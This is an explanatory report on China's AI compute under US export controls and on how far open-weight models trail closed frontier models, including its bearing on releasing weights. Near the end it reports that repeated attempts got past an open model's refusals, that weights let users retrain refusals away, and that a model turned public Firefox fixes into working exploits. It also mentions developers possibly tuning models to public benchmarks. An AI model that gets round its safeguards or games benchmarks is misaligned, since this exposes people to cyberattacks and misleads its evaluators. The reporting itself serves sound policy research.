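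DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have about as much computing power as Horinger has today.

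Estimating a country's total computing power requires tracking AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that does this with customs records and domestic production figures. Even a perfect count of the chips inside China would leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The case for export controls

Cottier and Bye write that Huawei lags Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency because of US export controls. This causal claim doesn't settle whether the controls are good policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping them. It finds that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects a 17-fold gap by 2027. Huawei's new chip for 2026 would be less powerful than the one it already had, according to the company's own roadmap.

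The number of chips matters as much as their quality. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplied together, those figures put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

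If these projections hold, the controls slow the growth of China's own supply of compute, so the delay they cause gets longer every year. For anyone who thinks a longer American lead makes AI safer, or who wants time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread, this is the strongest argument for the controls. The argument assumes that Chinese developers depend on Chinese chips.

### The case against

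They don't depend on them entirely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is nearly nine times the power in use at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt. If the figure is roughly right, the export controls have been much better at holding back Huawei than at keeping out Nvidia's chips.

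Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in third countries, which was simpler than smuggling them into China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

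Satellite images can't show whether the new rule applies to a data centre, so enforcement will depend on other information, such as who uses the site. Epoch AI's June table projected 490,000 H100-equivalents by October for one site in Malaysia, six times as many as at Horinger, but listed no user.

Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese companies have since released openly, and that the controls coincided with faster chip production in China. The link between the controls and chip production is only a correlation, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to economise anyway. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western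 chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

More efficient methods also do less to close the gap than they first appear to, because once they are published, American companies can use them too, on far more chips. The larger problem for the controls is that groups they never targeted can also use these methods, which could shorten the delay the controls were meant to create.

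The remote-access rule requires licences for such access rather than banning it outright, so how much it holds Chinese developers back will depend on how strictly the United States applies it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group considers strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, and thinks a path between them is more likely. Chinese companies would then probably keep some access to American chips.

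## 2024 to 2026: how far open models trail, and what that means for releasing weights

Training costs and chip controls limit who can build a frontier model, but they are no obstacle to someone who can download one. Cottier led a November 2024 Epoch AI report on how long an ability is available only through a company's paid service before an open-weight model offers it to everyone.

The team compared hundreds of notable open and closed models released since 2018, according to TIME. It looked at their performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, and at their training compute, which had historically been a good guide to ability. Cottier told the magazine that the best open model performed as well as closed models, but with a lag of about a year.

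That figure summarises very uneven results. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the report's range as roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. On WeirdML, a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, the same catch-up also took more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

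Meta caught up by using more computing power, not by finding a cheaper method. Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost twice the 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Few companies could afford that, and fewer still would then release the weights for free. Meta could release them because, as its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote, selling access to AI models was not its business.

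### A window for testing

Epoch AI's researchers concluded that the lag gives governments and AI labs time to assess what frontier models can do before open models can do the same. If a new closed model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, its developer can watch for abuse, ban users and tighten the safeguards, while software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Once an open model reaches that level, the developer's controls no longer matter much, but the fixes still help.

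For this to work, testers must find the danger while only closed models have it, and someone must act before an open model catches up.

Even good tests may come too late for some dangers. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that test, open models had almost caught up with the closed frontier model, whatever their average lag in other subjects.

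Acting in time is also hard, because a warning about a closed model doesn't enable anyone to stop an open one. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but not, so far, open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Reviewing closed models first fits the window argument. But if nobody can stop a developer in another country from publishing a model with the same ability, the window is useful only for preparing defences.

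### Measuring the lag

There is much more evidence on whether the lag has lasted, most of it from people other than Cottier. Epoch AI now measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months since January 2023. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Emberson, also for Epoch AI, put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

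The 2026 calculation takes the period one day at a time:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Look back at the models that have held the overall record, and find the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these counts. To decide what is "significantly better", Edwards and Emberson recalculate the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They count an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

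Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. By these scores alone, Kimi was five months behind on its release day. If it beats Gemini 3 Pro in just 5% of the samples, it counts as level with Gemini and the lag shrinks. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, their average lag rose from four months to six.

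Most of the apparent drop in the lag, from one year in the 2024 report to three months and then four in later estimates, reflects a change of method rather than a trend. Emberson's three-month average starts in January 2023, so it includes the whole period in which Meta was catching up with GPT-4. On the ECI, open models still took about 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, but Emberson averaged over levels of ability, and open models reached the levels just above GPT-4 much faster. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, came out 16 months after GPT-4, but its score was on par with that of the record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month old.

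The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. Emberson's average has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the 2026 calculation averages over days instead of levels of ability.

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests a longer lag. For each benchmark, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers generally cannot see. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests or leave test questions in the training data. Edwards and Emberson also suspect such tuning and say their own figure may therefore understate the gap.

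The private figure may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access could have helped its models. Private tests are still probably the better guide to practical ability, because developers can't prepare for a user's particular problem in advance.

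It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different combined index, has the lag peaking at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author strongly supports open models, puts the lag at a steady six months or so. The trend is hard to measure partly because the focus of benchmarks shifts about every 12 to 18 months, according to Interconnects, so a comparison over several years never covers quite the same abilities.

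All these measurements start when a closed model becomes public. Labs do not always release their best models, as Edwards and Emberson point out, and DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher. If a lab keeps a model internal for six months and an open model matches it four months after release, open developers are ten months behind the lab. Those six months help governments prepare only if the lab tests the model in that time and shares what it finds.

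### The lag in hacking ability

Specific dangerous abilities matter more to the window argument than the average does, and the best evidence is about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

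CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Their tests differ from AISI's, so comparing the results doesn't show whether the lag has grown since the summer. AISI also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

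### Cheaper to use

An open model is only useful to people who can afford to run it, and this is becoming much easier. In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Cottier tracked what it cost to match older models on six benchmarks. These examples use the study's trend prices for a million tokens:

| Level to match | First price | Last price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on general knowledge | $60 (Nov 2021) | $0.05 (Oct 2024) | about 12-fold |
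| GPT-4 on PhD-level science | $53 (Mar 2023) | $0.08 (Dec 2024) | about 40-fold |
| GPT-4o on PhD-level science | $11 (May 2024) | $0.21 (Dec 2024) | about 900-fold |

The 900-fold rate comes from extrapolating a 50-fold fall over seven months to a full year, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Cottier later raised the same concern about another study of inference costs, asking whether its author had tried more benchmarks, because the rate varied so much between them.

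Even if prices fell only ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Cottier's study, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 11 cents after twelve months. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, but the newest models often cost more to run than their predecessors because they are larger and reason for longer.

Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on the security tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

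People who pay a hosting company by the token still depend on that company, which can refuse them or record what they do. A model that runs on a home computer removes this check. Venkat Somala and Emberson found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A dangerous ability would therefore probably spread first to anyone able to rent or buy a powerful server, perhaps four to ten months after the closed model's release, and later to owners of a good gaming computer.

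### The dispute over releasing weights

Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told TIME in 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models keeps widening, regulators can concentrate on closed models, where any new danger will appear first and which are easier to regulate. If it narrows, she said, they have to think much harder about whether and how to regulate open models, which have no central entity to regulate. Because the lag is a matter of months, regulators will find open models hard to ignore.

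Seger also sees large benefits in openness. Open communities bring in people from more places and backgrounds, and they have to find efficient methods because they have less money than the big companies. Seger said that the AI in India's public services is almost entirely built on open models.

Another benefit is scrutiny. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, argued that any model that becomes basic infrastructure needs an open version so that people can find the source of its problems. Critics could check the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 for bias and copyright infringement, which they could not do with OpenAI's DALL-E. These checks required open data as well as open weights, and Meta, for one, published Llama's weights without the data. Weights alone are still valuable to researchers. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann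 and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights.

Users can also run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. Open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the use of closed models fluctuates with their relative price and capabilities, which suggests real competition.

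The case against release is that developers lose control of the model. AISI found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal. Users with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing, and Özcan and colleagues point to evidence that even well-meaning users can weaken its safeguards by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that if someone discovers a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users with bad intentions but not people who already have a copy.

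Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness also helps defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The objection is strong for slow defenders, but software companies that can fix their products quickly may gain more from open models than attackers do.

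Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers open a model further only as evidence shows that they can manage the risks. A careful developer can follow this rule and still achieve little, because a competitor may publish an equally capable model with hardly any testing. Each release may also make the next look harmless, because a developer that compares its new model only with existing open models may find a small added danger every time, while the total keeps growing.

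National rivalry complicates the dispute. In November 2024 Meta offered its Llama models to American defence and security agencies, arguing that American leadership in open-source AI was crucial for global security, TIME reported. Shortly before, Reuters had revealed that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Chinese developers have since become important suppliers of open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

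More American open models would make users less dependent on Chinese developers, but they would not keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since nobody can recall a model's weights after release, wherever it was developed. They could even make those abilities spread sooner. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If American companies release the weights of their best models to compete, the public may get comparable abilities in less time than that.

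### What limits on training compute can't reach

A limit on training compute can prevent or delay the training of a dangerous model, and so keep its weights from reaching the public. Once the weights are released, copying them is easy, and running or adapting the model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A government that tightened its limits after a dangerous release could slow the next model, but every existing copy would still work.

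Setting a limit that applies to the right models has also become harder since Cottier's 2024 report. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has about the same ECI score as Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, or about 86 times as much. The Grok figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but it would miss Kimi K2.5. A much lower threshold would include Kimi K2.5 but would also cover many more developers.

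Controlling chips can still limit how much someone does with a downloaded model, since running thousands of copies takes a lot of hardware. But some harmful uses need very little. In October 2026, Aiden Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each to develop and needed only one click from the victim.
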